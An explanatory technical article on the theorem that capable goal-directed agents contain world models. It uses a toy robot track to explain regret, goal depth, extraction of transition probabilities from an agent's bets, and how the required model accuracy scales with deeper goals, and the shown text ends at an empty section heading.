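# Regret bounds and goal depth: how accurate a learned world model must be for longer plans

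## What do regret, goal depth and world model mean here?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that books flights. A world model is information that can be used to predict how those surroundings respond to actions. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs one. Some build agents that learn an explicit model and plan with it (the model-based approach), while others train agents to act without one (model-free). In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve long sequences of sub-goals must hold accurate information about its environment, whichever approach its designers used.

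This is a result in probability theory. Most ways to misread it come from the terms "regret", "depth" and "world model", which have looser meanings elsewhere in the field.

### The environment

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a toy environment in which a robot moves along a track with five positions, numbered −2 to 2. The robot has two commands, left and right. Either can fail, in which case the robot stays where it is. Pressing right at the right-hand end, or left at the left-hand end, carries the robot back to the centre. Cifuentes leaves the reliability of the commands as symbols, but for illustration we can assume that right works 80% of the time and left 72%.

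The five positions are the states of this environment, and the two commands are its actions. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, pressing right at the centre has a 0.8 chance of leading to position 1 and a 0.2 chance of leading back to the centre. The track has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 transition probabilities. Thirty are zero, and the other twenty follow from the two reliabilities.

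A controlled Markov process consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the same process with a reward added is called a Markov decision process. Leaving out the reward makes sense here because the same track has to serve many different goals.

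Richens and colleagues add some standard assumptions. The environment is finite, and it is stationary, so the robot's motor doesn't wear out and change the probabilities halfway through. The agent can see which state it is in, and it has at least two actions, since otherwise it would have nothing to choose. Every state must also be reachable from every other by some sequence of actions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains that this rules out permanently isolated regions, so an agent can carry out a test from any starting point. If the robot could fall off the track, one bad move would end all its remaining attempts.

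In such an environment, an agent with no deadline can therefore get from any state to any other with probability 1. It takes transitions that have some chance of leading towards the target, and if it ends up off course, it tries again from wherever it landed. Each try has a non-zero chance of success, and the number of tries is unlimited. Even if the right command worked only 1% of the time, the chance of the robot still being stuck after 1,000 presses would be about 1 in 23,000.

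### What counts as a world model

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that "world model" is used for video generators, learned simulators, predictors of physical dynamics and systems that predict observations and actions jointly. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to help with understanding, prediction or decisions.

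Richens and colleagues use a much narrower definition, in which a world model is an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, each within some error ε of the true value. If the robot's model gives the right command a probability of 0.75 and the true probability is 0.80, the error on that transition is 0.05. An internal record of where the robot is now doesn't qualify, however accurate, because it contains no predictions. A table of one-step predictions is enough to simulate futures of any length, since in a Markov environment each predicted state can be used as the next starting point.

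This definition allows a world model to be inaccurate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address. The drone has a world model, but the model is wrong, so the drone will leave the pizza on the motorway, in traffic.

### The goal language

To say what an agent can do, one needs a precise way of writing down goals. Richens and colleagues borrow theirs from linear temporal logic, a notation that computer scientists use to specify what must happen and in what order. A basic goal is a set of acceptable situations (a state, an action, or both) together with one of three timings:

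- **Now:** the situation must hold at the current time step.
- **Next:** it must hold one time step later.
- **Eventually:** it must hold at some point, with no deadline.

Goals can then be combined in sequence. For example, this sequence requires the agent to make an uncertain move, return and make it again: eventually be at the centre and press right; next, be at position 1; eventually be at the centre and press right; next, be at position 1. The return trip succeeds with probability 1, for the reason above, so only the outcomes of the two presses are uncertain. The best possible agent achieves the whole sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

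"Next" means that if the robot presses right and stays put, it has failed the whole sequence and can't try again. Richens and colleagues chose their formula to rule out retries. A robot that failed fifty times and succeeded on the fifty-first would satisfy a looser formula that only required the transition to happen eventually. With unlimited retries, the best agent would succeed with certainty whether the command worked 80% of the time or 1%, so we couldn't use its success rate to tell these cases apart.

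The last ingredient is the either-or goal, which an agent can meet in either of two ways. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A competent robot has to compare the two options. It should look for the engineer if the repair is likely to fail, and attempt the repair if engineers are scarce. Its choice therefore depends on the probabilities in its environment, which is why either-or goals are so informative.

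### Depth is not time

The depth of a sequence, n, is the number of sub-goals in it. For an either-or goal it is the number in the longest branch. The move-and-return instruction has depth 4, or 5 if it opens with a "now" sub-goal that fixes the robot's first action. The goals in the 2025 proof all have this second form. Each attempt at a transition costs two sub-goals, one for getting into position and one for the outcome, so m attempts give a depth of n = 2m + 1. (The letters shift between papers. Nayebi calls the number of attempts itself the goal depth, so 50 there is 101 by the 2025 definition.)

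A goal's depth doesn't determine how long it takes to achieve. For some goals, depth and duration increase together. If every step of a repair is a "next", then ten more steps mean ten more sub-goals. But a single "eventually" can take any amount of time. For example, "eventually be at the right-hand end" has depth 1. Starting from the centre, it takes two and a half presses on average with a command that works 80% of the time, and two hundred with a command that works 1% of the time. The goal has the same depth with either command, and the best achievable chance of success is 1 in both cases.

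This framework therefore doesn't penalize an agent for being slow. Cifuentes points out that once the agent has made the right opening choice, wandering at random can be an optimal way to carry out the goals used in the proof, because it eventually reaches the required state. He adds that a time penalty might make his own version of the theorem false. So an agent can have a perfect record on deep goals and still be far too slow to be useful, and evidence about fast agents, or agents with deadlines, addresses a slightly different question.

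Horizon refers to duration, the number of time steps over which an agent acts or someone runs a model forward. Zhu uses the word this way for an episode of T transitions. Richens and colleagues often write "long horizon" when they mean deep, and their conference poster, *General agents need world models*, puts "horizon" in brackets after "maximum goal depth". Evaluators also report a "time horizon" for current AI systems, which Levine defines as the hardest task a system completes about half the time, with difficulty measured by how long a skilled human needs. In May 2026 it was about sixteen hours for software tasks. That figure measures human working time, and one can't convert it into a number of sub-goals or time steps without knowing a good deal about the tasks.

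### Regret

In the theorem, an agent is a policy, a rule that takes what has happened so far (the history) and returns the next action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same agent can respond to different instructions. Richens and colleagues assume the policy is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same action for the same history and goal.

Regret, written δ, measures how far such an agent falls short of the best possible one:

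δ = 1 − (the agent's chance of achieving the goal) ÷ (the best achievable chance)

One goal that Cifuentes uses is to eventually be at either end of the track, and next be at the centre. A robot that goes to the right-hand end and presses right succeeds with probability 0.80, and no policy does better. A robot that goes left succeeds with probability 0.72, so its regret is 1 − 0.72/0.80 = 0.1.

A much harder goal is to make the uncertain move seventeen times without a failure, returning to the centre in between. Even a perfect agent will manage this only about 2% of the time. If the best achievable chance is exactly 2% and an agent achieves 1.8%, its regret is again 0.1, although it fails 98.2% of the time. Richens and colleagues call δ a "failure rate", which wrongly suggests that it measures how often the agent fails. Nayebi's term for the same quantity, "normalized regret", is less likely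 to mislead.

Elsewhere, regret usually means an absolute gap. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward an agent missed by not acting optimally. In presenting an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changed environments, Levine defines it as the difference in utility between the agent's policy and the best one. The choice between an absolute and a relative measure matters most for hard goals. On the 2% goal, an agent that never tried would be within an absolute shortfall of 0.1, but a relative shortfall of 0.1 would still require it to succeed 1.8% of the time. The two measures agree for a goal that the best agent always achieves.

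A regret bound in the 2025 sense is also a worst-case guarantee. It covers every goal up to depth n and every possible starting state, so an agent that is perfect on all goals but one, and always fails at that one, has δ = 1. This is a demanding standard for any real system, but it concerns only how often the agent succeeds. The agent doesn't have to plan, have consistent preferences or be rational in any other sense.

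### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and extraction

Given any two of a world model, a goal and a policy, one can try to work out the third. Planning is the familiar case. Machado, in a University of Alberta lecture on reinforcement learning, defines it as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. For example, suppose the robot's right command works 80% of the time and its left command 72%. Someone who knows this and wants the robot to visit an end and go straight back to the centre can work out that it should go right.

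Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the model. An observer who knows how the commands work and sees the robot return to the centre from wherever it is may conclude that its goal is to be at the centre.

Extraction, the method behind the 2025 theorem, recovers the world model from the agent's policy and goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and extraction as querying that mapping with different tasks. The experimenter never looks inside the agent. Extraction recovers the information that the agent's choices carry about the environment, but doesn't establish whether the agent stores that information in any recognisable form or uses it to plan.

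One example of behaviour is rarely enough to solve either inverse problem. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward only from optimal behaviour in several environments, and that extraction likewise needs behaviour under several goals. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone. For example, a robot might head for the right-hand end because the right command is more reliable or because somebody told it to visit that end, and its movements would look the same. Extraction avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the goals and so knows what they are.

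The track also illustrates how regret relates to model error. Suppose the robot's model correctly puts the left command's reliability at 0.72, but puts the right command's at 0.75 when the truth is 0.80. If the goal is to visit an end and return at once to the centre, the robot still goes right, so its regret is zero. If the model puts the right command at 0.70, the robot goes left and its regret is 0.1. An outsider who has no model, but knows that the robot has zero regret and sees it go right, learns only that the right command is at least as reliable as the left. If the outsider knows only that regret is at most 0.1, the right command could be up to 10% less reliable than the left.

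Longer tasks raise two questions. The first is what competence implies about the world model. If an agent has low regret on goals of depth n, how accurate must the information in its choices be, and how quickly does that requirement tighten as n grows? The second is how errors in the model affect competence. If an agent plans with a model whose error is ε, how much does its chance of success fall, and how much worse does that loss get as the plan gets longer?

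## How can a world model be read off an agent's choices?

Richens and colleagues answered the question of what competence implies with a formula. Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, and someone who can't see inside the agent wants to know a transition probability p. From the agent's choices alone, this outsider can compute an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

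This is Theorem 1 of their paper, and it holds for any depth above 1 and any regret below 1. Depth is in the denominator, so the error bound shrinks as the goals get deeper. The bound grows with regret and becomes useless as δ approaches 1. They also derived a sharper bound for small δ and large n, which scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n), where O(1/n) means at most some fixed multiple of 1/n once n is large.

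The formula is easier to use in attempts than in depth. Since m attempts make a depth of n = 2m + 1, we have n − 1 = 2m, and the twos cancel:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1−p) / (m(1−δ)) )

The proof shows how to compute p̂ by offering the agent a series of bets, so it is also an algorithm for extracting the world model.

### The bet

Suppose the motor of the robot on the five-position track has worn down, so that the right command now works only 30% of the time. The wear has since stopped, so the environment is stationary again. The outsider knows that the robot is good at achieving goals, but doesn't know the 30% figure, can't press the button and can't read the robot's memory.

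The outsider offers the robot an either-or goal. The robot must press right at the centre m times, returning to the centre between presses, and a press succeeds if the robot is at position 1 one time step later. Before it starts these presses, the robot must commit to an outcome with its first command, which is right for "at most k successes" and left for "more than k successes".

Nayebi describes this as a one-shot binary commitment. In his version, the signalling actions have their own names and the count of attempts starts only after the signal, which makes it clear that the first command only picks a branch.

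The definition closes some loopholes. The robot can't win "at most k" by refusing to press the button, because all m attempts have to take place. An agent with more than two actions can't avoid the bet by starting with a third action, because it would then be certain to fail and its regret on that goal would be 1. The agent is also assumed to be deterministic, so it gives a single answer to each bet.

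The goal language has no way to count, so expressing "at most 30 successes in 100 attempts" means writing out every order in which the successes and failures could occur. As Cifuentes notes, "exactly r successes in m attempts" takes as many sequences as there are ways to choose r things from m. For exactly 30 out of 100, that is about 3 × 10²⁵. The two sides of the bet together cover every possible string of 100 outcomes, about 10³⁰. The depth is still only 201, since extra branches don't add to it. Cifuentes also found a test that needs only two branches per goal, with an error that shrinks faster, as O(log n/n).

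### The best achievable chances

To learn anything from the robot's answer, the outsider has to know how good each option is for a perfect agent. Once the robot has committed itself, there is little room for skill. Each press works with probability p whatever happened before, and the robot can always get back to the centre eventually. The number of successes, X, therefore follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin:

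P(X = r) = [m! / (r!(m−r)!)] × pʳ(1−p)ᵐ⁻ʳ

The best chance of achieving "at most k" is P(X ≤ k), and the best chance of achieving "more than k" is P(X > k).

We still have to rule out a better policy. Richens and colleagues do so by imagining an extra button that instantly and reliably returns the robot to the centre from anywhere. The button can't lower the best achievable chance of success, since the robot is free to ignore it. With the button, the best policy is clearly to return, attempt, and repeat, and its chance of success is exactly the binomial one. The ordinary robot also gets back with probability 1, and the extra time it takes doesn't count. It therefore does just as well as the robot with the button, so no policy can do better.

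The two chances add up to 1, so at least one of them is always a half or more. An agent can fall short of the better one by choosing the wrong side of the bet, or by choosing the right side and then botching the execution, for example by wandering off and never completing its attempts. The proof doesn't need to tell these apart. Botching can only push the agent's success below the best chance for the side it chose. So if an agent with regret δ chooses "at most k", the following must be true:

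P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k)

If it chooses "more than k", the same holds with the two sides exchanged.

The regret guarantee therefore limits what the agent can believe, or at least what it can act on. Suppose the worn robot thought that its right command worked 35% of the time rather than 30%. Offered a bet with m = 100 and k = 34, it would choose "more than 34", which it would consider slightly more likely. That side actually wins only 16% of the time, while the other wins 84%, so the robot's regret on this goal would be about 0.8. The five-point error behind this regret might never matter when the robot makes a single press.

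### The switching point

The outsider repeats the bet for each k from 0 to m. At k = 0, "more than k" needs only one success in m attempts, so it is usually the better side. At k = m, "at most k" always wins. The agent therefore has to switch from "more than k" to "at most k" somewhere in between.

An agent with zero regret switches at the median of the distribution, the smallest k for which P(X ≤ k) is at least 1/2. (If the two sides are equal, it may take either.) The median of a binomial distribution is within 1 of its mean, mp, so dividing the switching point by m gives p to within 1/m.

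An agent with some regret may switch a little early or a little late. Since P(X > k) = 1 − P(X ≤ k), the inequality above rearranges to

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

For δ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.474, so the agent must reject a side of the bet that has less than a 47.4% chance, but may take either side if both have between 47.4% and 52.6%. The values of k that allow either choice form a band around the median, and the band widens as δ increases. Cifuentes plots the band for 20 attempts at a transition with p = 0.35 and an agent with δ = 0.2. This agent may also randomise, which widens the band further, but only k = 6 and k = 7 fall inside it.

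Let k\* be the first k at which the agent chooses "at most k". The proof needs only two of the agent's answers:

- At k\* it chose "at most k\*", so P(X ≤ k\*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
- At k\* − 1 it chose "more than k\* − 1", which is the same as "at least k\*", so P(X ≥ k\*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) too.

(If the agent switches at k = 0, there is no earlier answer, but the second condition still holds because P(X ≥ 0) = 1.) A good share of the distribution therefore lies on each side of k\*, so k\* can't be far out in either tail.

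How far out could it be? Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which applies to any random quantity with a mean and a standard deviation. The chance that such a quantity lands t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same goes for landing below. Suppose k\* is t standard deviations above the mean. Then

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ P(X ≥ k\*) ≤ 1/(1 + t²)

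Turning the fractions over gives 1 + t² ≤ (2 − δ)/(1 − δ) = 1 + 1/(1 − δ), and so t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). If k\* is below the mean, the other condition gives the same limit. The standard deviation of X is √(mp(1−p)), so

|k\* − mp| ≤ √( mp(1−p) / (1−δ) )

Dividing by m and taking p̂ = k\*/m gives the theorem.

### The sharper form

Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, so its bound is loose for a well-behaved one like the binomial. Even for a perfect agent, the bound only places k\* within one standard deviation of the mean, although we know that such an agent switches at the median.

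For large m the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution, and the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the difference between them. Richens and colleagues use this bound instead of Chebyshev's inequality when regret is small. The agent may then switch only where the cumulative probability is between roughly ½ − δ/4 and ½ + δ/4. Near its centre, the cumulative normal curve is almost a straight line, with a slope of 1/√(2π) per standard deviation. So a deviation of δ/4 in probability corresponds to a shift in k of √(2π) × δ/4, or about 0.63δ, standard deviations, whereas Chebyshev's inequality allowed a shift of at least one standard deviation.

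With (k\* − ½)/m as the estimate, their result is approximately

|p̂ − p| ≤ δ√( πp(1−p) / (8m) ) + (½ + √(2π))/m

The term containing δ accounts for the agent's regret. The other term remains even for a perfect agent, because k must be a whole number and the normal curve is only an approximation. Its constant is about 3.0, which is conservative, since the preceding lines of the proof support about 1.75.

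This form requires a small δ and a value of mp(1−p) well above 1. The second condition means that the outsider should expect a fair number of both successes and failures in m attempts, which requires a very large m if the transition is rare.

### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the 2025 paper turns the proof into a procedure. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Choose the transition to estimate (a state, an action and a next state), a number of attempts m, and a second action for the agent to use as its other signal.
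2. Starting from the lowest k, give the agent the either-or goal and note its first action.
3. Stop at the first k for which the agent signals "at most k", and call this k\*.
4. Return k\* divided by m, with a half subtracted from k\* if one wants the small-regret version.
5. Do the same for every other transition.

The outsider needs only the agent's first action, so the robot never has to carry out the 100 presses. Nayebi makes the same point about his estimator, which someone can compute by querying the policy, without running the agent and counting outcomes. The attempts in the formula are hypothetical and belong to a goal that the agent knows how to pursue.

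Trying the values of k one at a time takes up to m queries for each transition. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |S|²|A| transition probabilities, so Nayebi puts the number of goals needed for a whole model on the order of m|A||S|². With m = 100, that is up to 5,000 queries for the track and up to 200,000 for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search is much quicker. The outsider starts with a k in the middle of the range. If the agent chooses "at most k", the switching point is k or lower, and otherwise it is higher. Each answer removes about half of the remaining candidates. With 100 attempts there are 101 candidates, and seven queries are always enough. With 1,000 attempts, ten are. The track then takes at most 350 queries and the larger environment 14,000.

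The binary search works even if the agent switches more than once. Inside the band, an agent with some regret could answer "at most" at k = 29, "more than" at 30 and "at most" again at 31 without breaking its guarantee. A binary search might then find a different switching point from a step-by-step search, but the proof works with any pair of neighbouring answers in which "more than" is followed by "at most".

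Richens and colleagues state their binomial lemma only for transitions to a different state. The probability of staying in the same state is then found by subtracting the other probabilities from 1. This isn't a problem on the track, where each command has only one other possible outcome. In an environment with many outcomes per action, the errors in the other probabilities would add up in the probability of staying put.

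### A worked example

Suppose the true probability is p = 0.3, the robot's regret is at most δ = 0.1, and there are 100 attempts, so the depth is 201. A binary search might first try k = 49, where the robot chooses "at most", and then 24, where it chooses "more than". The robot then chooses "at most" at 36 and 30, and "more than" at 27, 28 and 29. Its choice switches to "at most" at k = 30, so the estimate of p is 30/100 = 0.30.

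For this example the robot had no freedom at all. The chance of at most 29 successes is 46.2%, which is below the 47.4% threshold, so the robot had to choose "more than 29". The chance of more than 30 is 45.1%, so it had to choose "at most 30". Every agent with regret of 0.1 or less would have given the same answers. At δ = 0.2 the switching point could be 29, 30 or 31, for an error of at most 0.01. (It helps that 0.3 × 100 is a whole number. With p = 0.304, the best possible estimate in steps of 0.01 would still be slightly off.)

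The theorem guarantees much less accuracy than this. Its error bound is √(0.21/90), or about 0.048, at 100 attempts and about 0.015 at 1,000. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 2,330 attempts, which means a goal depth of nearly 4,700. The small-regret formula gives about 0.033 at 100 attempts and 0.004 at 1,000, and reaches 0.01 at around 355.

The bound also contains p, which the outsider is trying to find. The outsider can assume the worst case, p = ½, which gives 0.053 at 100 attempts, but a better method is to solve the two conditions on k\* numerically for p. If the robot switches at 30 and its regret is at most 0.1, then p must lie between about 0.293 and 0.309, so the same seven answers give p with an error of less than 0.01. Nearly all of the slack in this example comes from Chebyshev's inequality rather than from the bets.

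Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, report that for simulated agents, at 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds the average error of the recovered probabilities by 5.3 percentage points. This seems too high, because the bound for 100 attempts is at most 5.03 points for any p. They probably entered 100 as the depth instead of 201. Correcting this reduces the gap to roughly 3.6 points. The average error is about 0.3 points, so the bound is still more than ten times as large. They also derive a tighter bound, O(1/n) + O(δ), from a different set of bets.

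### Comparison with watching the robot

For a perfect agent, the bound in Theorem 1 equals √(p(1−p)/m), the standard error of a proportion. This is the typical error in estimating a probability p by counting successes in m trials. For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 5% larger (0.048 rather than 0.046 at 100 attempts).

Reading the robot's choices gives a more reliable estimate than watching it press the button 100 times, provided that the robot meets its regret guarantee. The extraction error then never exceeds its bound and is usually far smaller, as the example showed. Someone who watched 100 real presses would be off by more than 0.046 about a third of the time, and occasionally by much more. The two formulas look alike because both contain the spread of a binomial distribution. With real presses, that spread is noise in the outsider's data, whereas the bets have no noise and the spread only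 determines how sharply the better side changes as k increases.

If the robot learned about its right command by pressing it, it would have needed roughly 2,600 presses to bring its own standard error down to 0.009. The outsider benefits from this experience by asking seven questions.

The outsider also has to know from some other source that the robot's regret is low, because the answers alone don't show it. A robot that wrongly believed its command worked half the time would answer the bets just as consistently, and the algorithm would return 0.5 with no sign of error. The theorem still holds, because this robot would lose badly if it had to play out its bets and so doesn't satisfy the premise of low regret.

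### Rare and certain transitions

The theorem bounds the absolute error. For rare transitions one usually cares about the relative error (the error as a fraction of p), and there the guarantee is much weaker. Dividing the bound by p gives √((1−p)/(pm(1−δ))), which increases as p gets smaller. With δ = 0.1, the figures are:

| Attempts (m) | Depth (n) | Error bound at p = 0.3 | As a share of p | Error bound at p = 0.01 | As a share of p |
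|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 0.048 | 16% | 0.010 | 105% |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 5% | 0.0033 | 33% |
| 11,000 | 22,001 | 0.0046 | 1.5% | 0.0010 | 10% |

At 100 attempts, the absolute error bound is smaller for the rare transition than for the common one, but it is still too large to distinguish an event that happens once in 100 presses from one that never happens. Guaranteeing a relative error of 10% takes about 260 attempts when p = 0.3 and 11,000 when p = 0.01.

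When p is exactly 0 or 1, the factor p(1−p) vanishes and the bound is zero. This follows from the bets. If a transition is impossible, "more than k successes" is certain to lose for every k. An agent that chose it would have a regret of 1, so any agent with δ below 1 chooses "at most 0", and the estimate is 0. If a transition is certain, "at most k" is certain to lose until k reaches m, so the agent switches at m and the estimate is 1. Thirty of the fifty transition probabilities on the robot's track are zero, and even a rather incompetent agent would reveal all thirty correctly.

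This requires the search to include k = 0 and the estimate to be k\*/m. The published pseudocode starts at k = 1 and subtracts the half step, so for an impossible transition it returns 1/(2m), or 0.005 at 100 attempts. It also depends on the type of bet. Lu and colleagues have the agent choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. If the transition is impossible, both bets are certain to lose for any r above zero, and the agent's choice carries no information. They therefore go back to "at most" and "more than" for probabilities of 0 and 1.

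Even when an estimate is exactly right, the outsider may be unable to tell. An estimate of 0 is correct if the transition is impossible, but the agent may give the same answers if the transition is only rare. For a perfect agent and 100 attempts, any probability below about 0.007 comes out as 0, because no successes is then more likely than at least one. Richens and colleagues call this a sparsity bias. It also rounds probabilities very close to 1 up to 1. With δ = 0.1, an outsider who gets an estimate of 0 from 100 attempts can conclude only that the transition's probability is at most about 0.0074.

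Suppose the worn motor faults on one in 200 presses at the centre, throwing the robot to the far left end. A robot with a perfect record on goals of depth 201 would still choose "at most 0 faults in 100 presses", because that bet wins 61% of the time. The extracted model would contain no fault, so a simulation run with it would never show one, although 1,000 real presses would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. With this series of bets, even a perfect robot's choices would reveal the fault only when the bets covered at least 139 presses.

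The robot's choices on other goals may reveal the fault at a much smaller depth. The theorem's premise covers every goal up to depth n, including goals that compare different transitions. Suppose the outsider already knows that the left command works 72% of the time, and offers the robot a choice between one fault in a single press and a run of successful left presses. The fault has a 0.50% chance, while sixteen left presses in a row have a 0.52% chance of all succeeding and seventeen have a 0.38% chance. A perfect robot would therefore prefer the run of sixteen to the fault, but the fault to the run of seventeen. From these choices, the outsider can infer that the fault's probability is between 0.38% and 0.52%, using goals no deeper than 35. Because regret is a relative measure, a robot with δ = 0.1 would blur each end of this range by only about a tenth. However, a small error in the 72%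 would compound over sixteen or seventeen presses.

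## How much more accurate must the model be as goals get deeper?

The error bound in Theorem 1 shrinks as 1/√m, but it may be looser than the accuracy that deeper goals require. The theorem would still hold if the true requirement were a hundred times stricter, or if the allowable error fell as 1/m. To find the requirement, we have to argue in the other direction by taking an agent whose model is wrong by ε, letting it plan perfectly with that model, and calculating its regret.

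### The cost of a one-point error

Suppose the worn robot believes that its right command works 31% of the time, when it actually works 30% of the time, and the rest of its model is correct. The outsider offers it the same bets as before, with 1,000 attempts. The robot expects 310 successes, so it still chooses "more than 309". The actual number of successes has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 14.5. "More than 309" wins about a quarter of the time and the other side wins about three-quarters, so the robot's regret on this bet is about two-thirds.

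In general, the error moves the robot's switching point by mε successes, and the standard deviation is √(mp(1−p)). Dividing one by the other gives the shift in standard deviations:

z = ε√( m / (p(1−p)) )

Let Φ(z) be the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. At the worst threshold, the side that the robot rejects wins with a chance of about Φ(z) and the side it picks with a chance of about 1 − Φ(z). Its regret is therefore

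δ = 2 − 1/Φ(z)

With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the normal approximation gives a regret of 0.29 at 100 attempts, 0.68 at 1,000 and 0.985 at 10,000. The approximation ignores the fact that thresholds are whole numbers, which matters at 100 attempts, where the exact regret is 0.18. A robot that estimated p as 0.305 would have no regret there, since it would still switch at 30. At 1,000 attempts the exact regret is 0.66, and at 10,000 the exact and approximate figures are almost equal.

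The same one-point error matters much more as the number of attempts, m, grows because it shifts the expected total in proportion to m, while chance variation grows only as √m. At 100 attempts, the shift is one success and the standard deviation is 4.6. At 10,000, the shift is 100 successes and the standard deviation is 46.

Holding δ fixed as m grows requires holding z fixed, so ε must fall as 1/√m. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the model error can be at most about 0.030/√m, or 0.0003 at 10,000 attempts. Because thresholds are whole numbers, this formula is reliable for such a low regret only well beyond 1,000 attempts. The result also applies to agents without an explicit model, because any deterministic agent that switches mε successes too late makes the same wrong choice and has at least this much regret.

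The allowed error therefore shrinks at the rate in Theorem 1, but it is much smaller than the theorem's bound. For δ = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 0.48/√m, sixteen times what the calculation above allows. A robot whose model was that wrong would have a regret of about 0.83 on its worst bet. The sharper form for small δ is much closer to the calculation, since its δ term allows a shift of 0.063 standard deviations when δ = 0.1, compared with 0.066 above.

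Richens and colleagues point out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. An agent that may lose nine-tenths of its best achievable chance of success can tolerate about twenty times the model error of an agent that may lose only one-tenth. But if its goal involves about 400 times as many attempts, its model must be about as accurate as the other agent's.

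A robot that learns p by pressing the button needs a number of practice presses proportional to 1/ε², and therefore to m, the number of attempts in the goal. For δ = 0.1, it needs roughly 230 practice presses per attempt, or 2.3 million for a goal with 10,000 attempts.

### Worst-case and average regret

These figures are for the worst threshold. At 10,000 attempts, the robot that believes 0.31 chooses wrongly for k between 3,000 and 3,099 and correctly for the other 99% or so of thresholds. Its regret averaged over all thresholds is only 0.007. At 1,000 attempts the average is 0.004, and it never exceeds about 0.01 at any goal depth, because the robot misjudges only a fraction ε of the bets. Someone who tested this robot on randomly chosen bets would therefore see little sign of a problem with deep goals.

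Nayebi proved a version of the theorem for average regret, and the corresponding term in his bound doesn't shrink with depth. If an agent's average regret over all transitions and thresholds is at most δ̄, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√m + δ̄/c + O(1/m)

The constants t and c depend on a margin γ that the analyst chooses between 0 and ½. If the better side of a bet wins with probability below ½ + γ, the bet is close to a coin flip, and the agent can get it wrong with little regret. The t/√m term accounts for these bets. On the remaining bets, each wrong choice adds enough regret that the average regret limits how often the agent makes one. Nayebi's estimate of p is essentially the share of thresholds at which the agent chooses "more than k", so each wrong choice moves it by 1/m, and the share of wrong choices becomes the error. With γ = ¼, t is about 1.73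 and c is about 0.67, which gives a bound of 1.73/√m + 1.5δ̄.

The robot example shows that a better proof could not remove the δ̄ term. On very deep bets, the robot's average regret is about 0.01 and its model error is 0.01, so an average regret of δ̄ can't guarantee an error much below δ̄ at any depth. The model must become more accurate as goals get deeper only when regret has to be low for every goal, including the few that fall between what the agent believes and the truth.

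### Goals in which every attempt must come out the same way

The counting bets tolerate more model error than a goal that requires every attempt to succeed, because "at most 300 successes" covers an enormous number of sequences and an unbroken run of successes is only one. If the left command's true reliability is 72% and the robot's estimate is 73%, the robot overestimates the chance of one successful press by 1.4%, but the chance of seventeen in a row by 26%.

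Richens and colleagues give this compounding of errors as their reason for limiting the depth of an agent's goals in their definition. However, the counting bets in their proof don't have this property, because the regret there comes from a shift against a spread. It appears when the outsider offers a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. The best achievable chances are p^r and (1−p)^s, so a robot that overestimates p by ε overrates each success by a fraction of about ε/p and underrates each failure by about ε/(1−p). If it is nearly indifferent and picks the successes, its regret is approximately

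1 − exp( −ε( r/p + s/(1−p) ) )

Both r and s appear in the exponent, so the length of the goal multiplies the error. Given a choice between 31 successes in a row and 98 failures in a row, the robot that believes p is 0.31 slightly prefers the successes. The true p is 0.3, which makes the failures more than ten times as likely, so the robot's regret is 0.91. The same model error led to a regret of 0.18 on counting bets of about this depth.

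When the longer run has m attempts, the exponent for p = 0.3 is about 2.4εm. Keeping regret at 0.1 requires an error of at most about 0.044/m, or about 0.0004 at 100 attempts and 0.00004 at 1,000. Accuracy must improve in proportion to depth, and the practice needed grows with the square of depth. The robot would need about 1.1 million presses to prepare for runs of 100 attempts and 110 million for runs of 1,000.

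For a fixed regret, the model's error never has to shrink faster than 1/m, at least for goals made up of successes and failures in at most m attempts at one transition. If the robot overestimates p as q, each attempt can distort its comparison of two sequences by a factor of at most q(1−p)/(p(1−q)), so m attempts can distort it by at most that factor to the power m. For p = 0.3, an error of about 0.022/m is therefore small enough to keep regret below 0.1 on every such goal. This is half the figure above, so 1/m is the right rate.

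This also changes how to read the 1/√n in Theorem 1. The theorem assumes low regret on every goal up to depth n, which includes long runs as well as counting bets. An agent that met this assumption would need a model whose error shrinks as 1/n. The slower 1/√n rate comes from the bets the outsider uses in the proof and the inequality used to analyse them.

### Cifuentes's two-branch test

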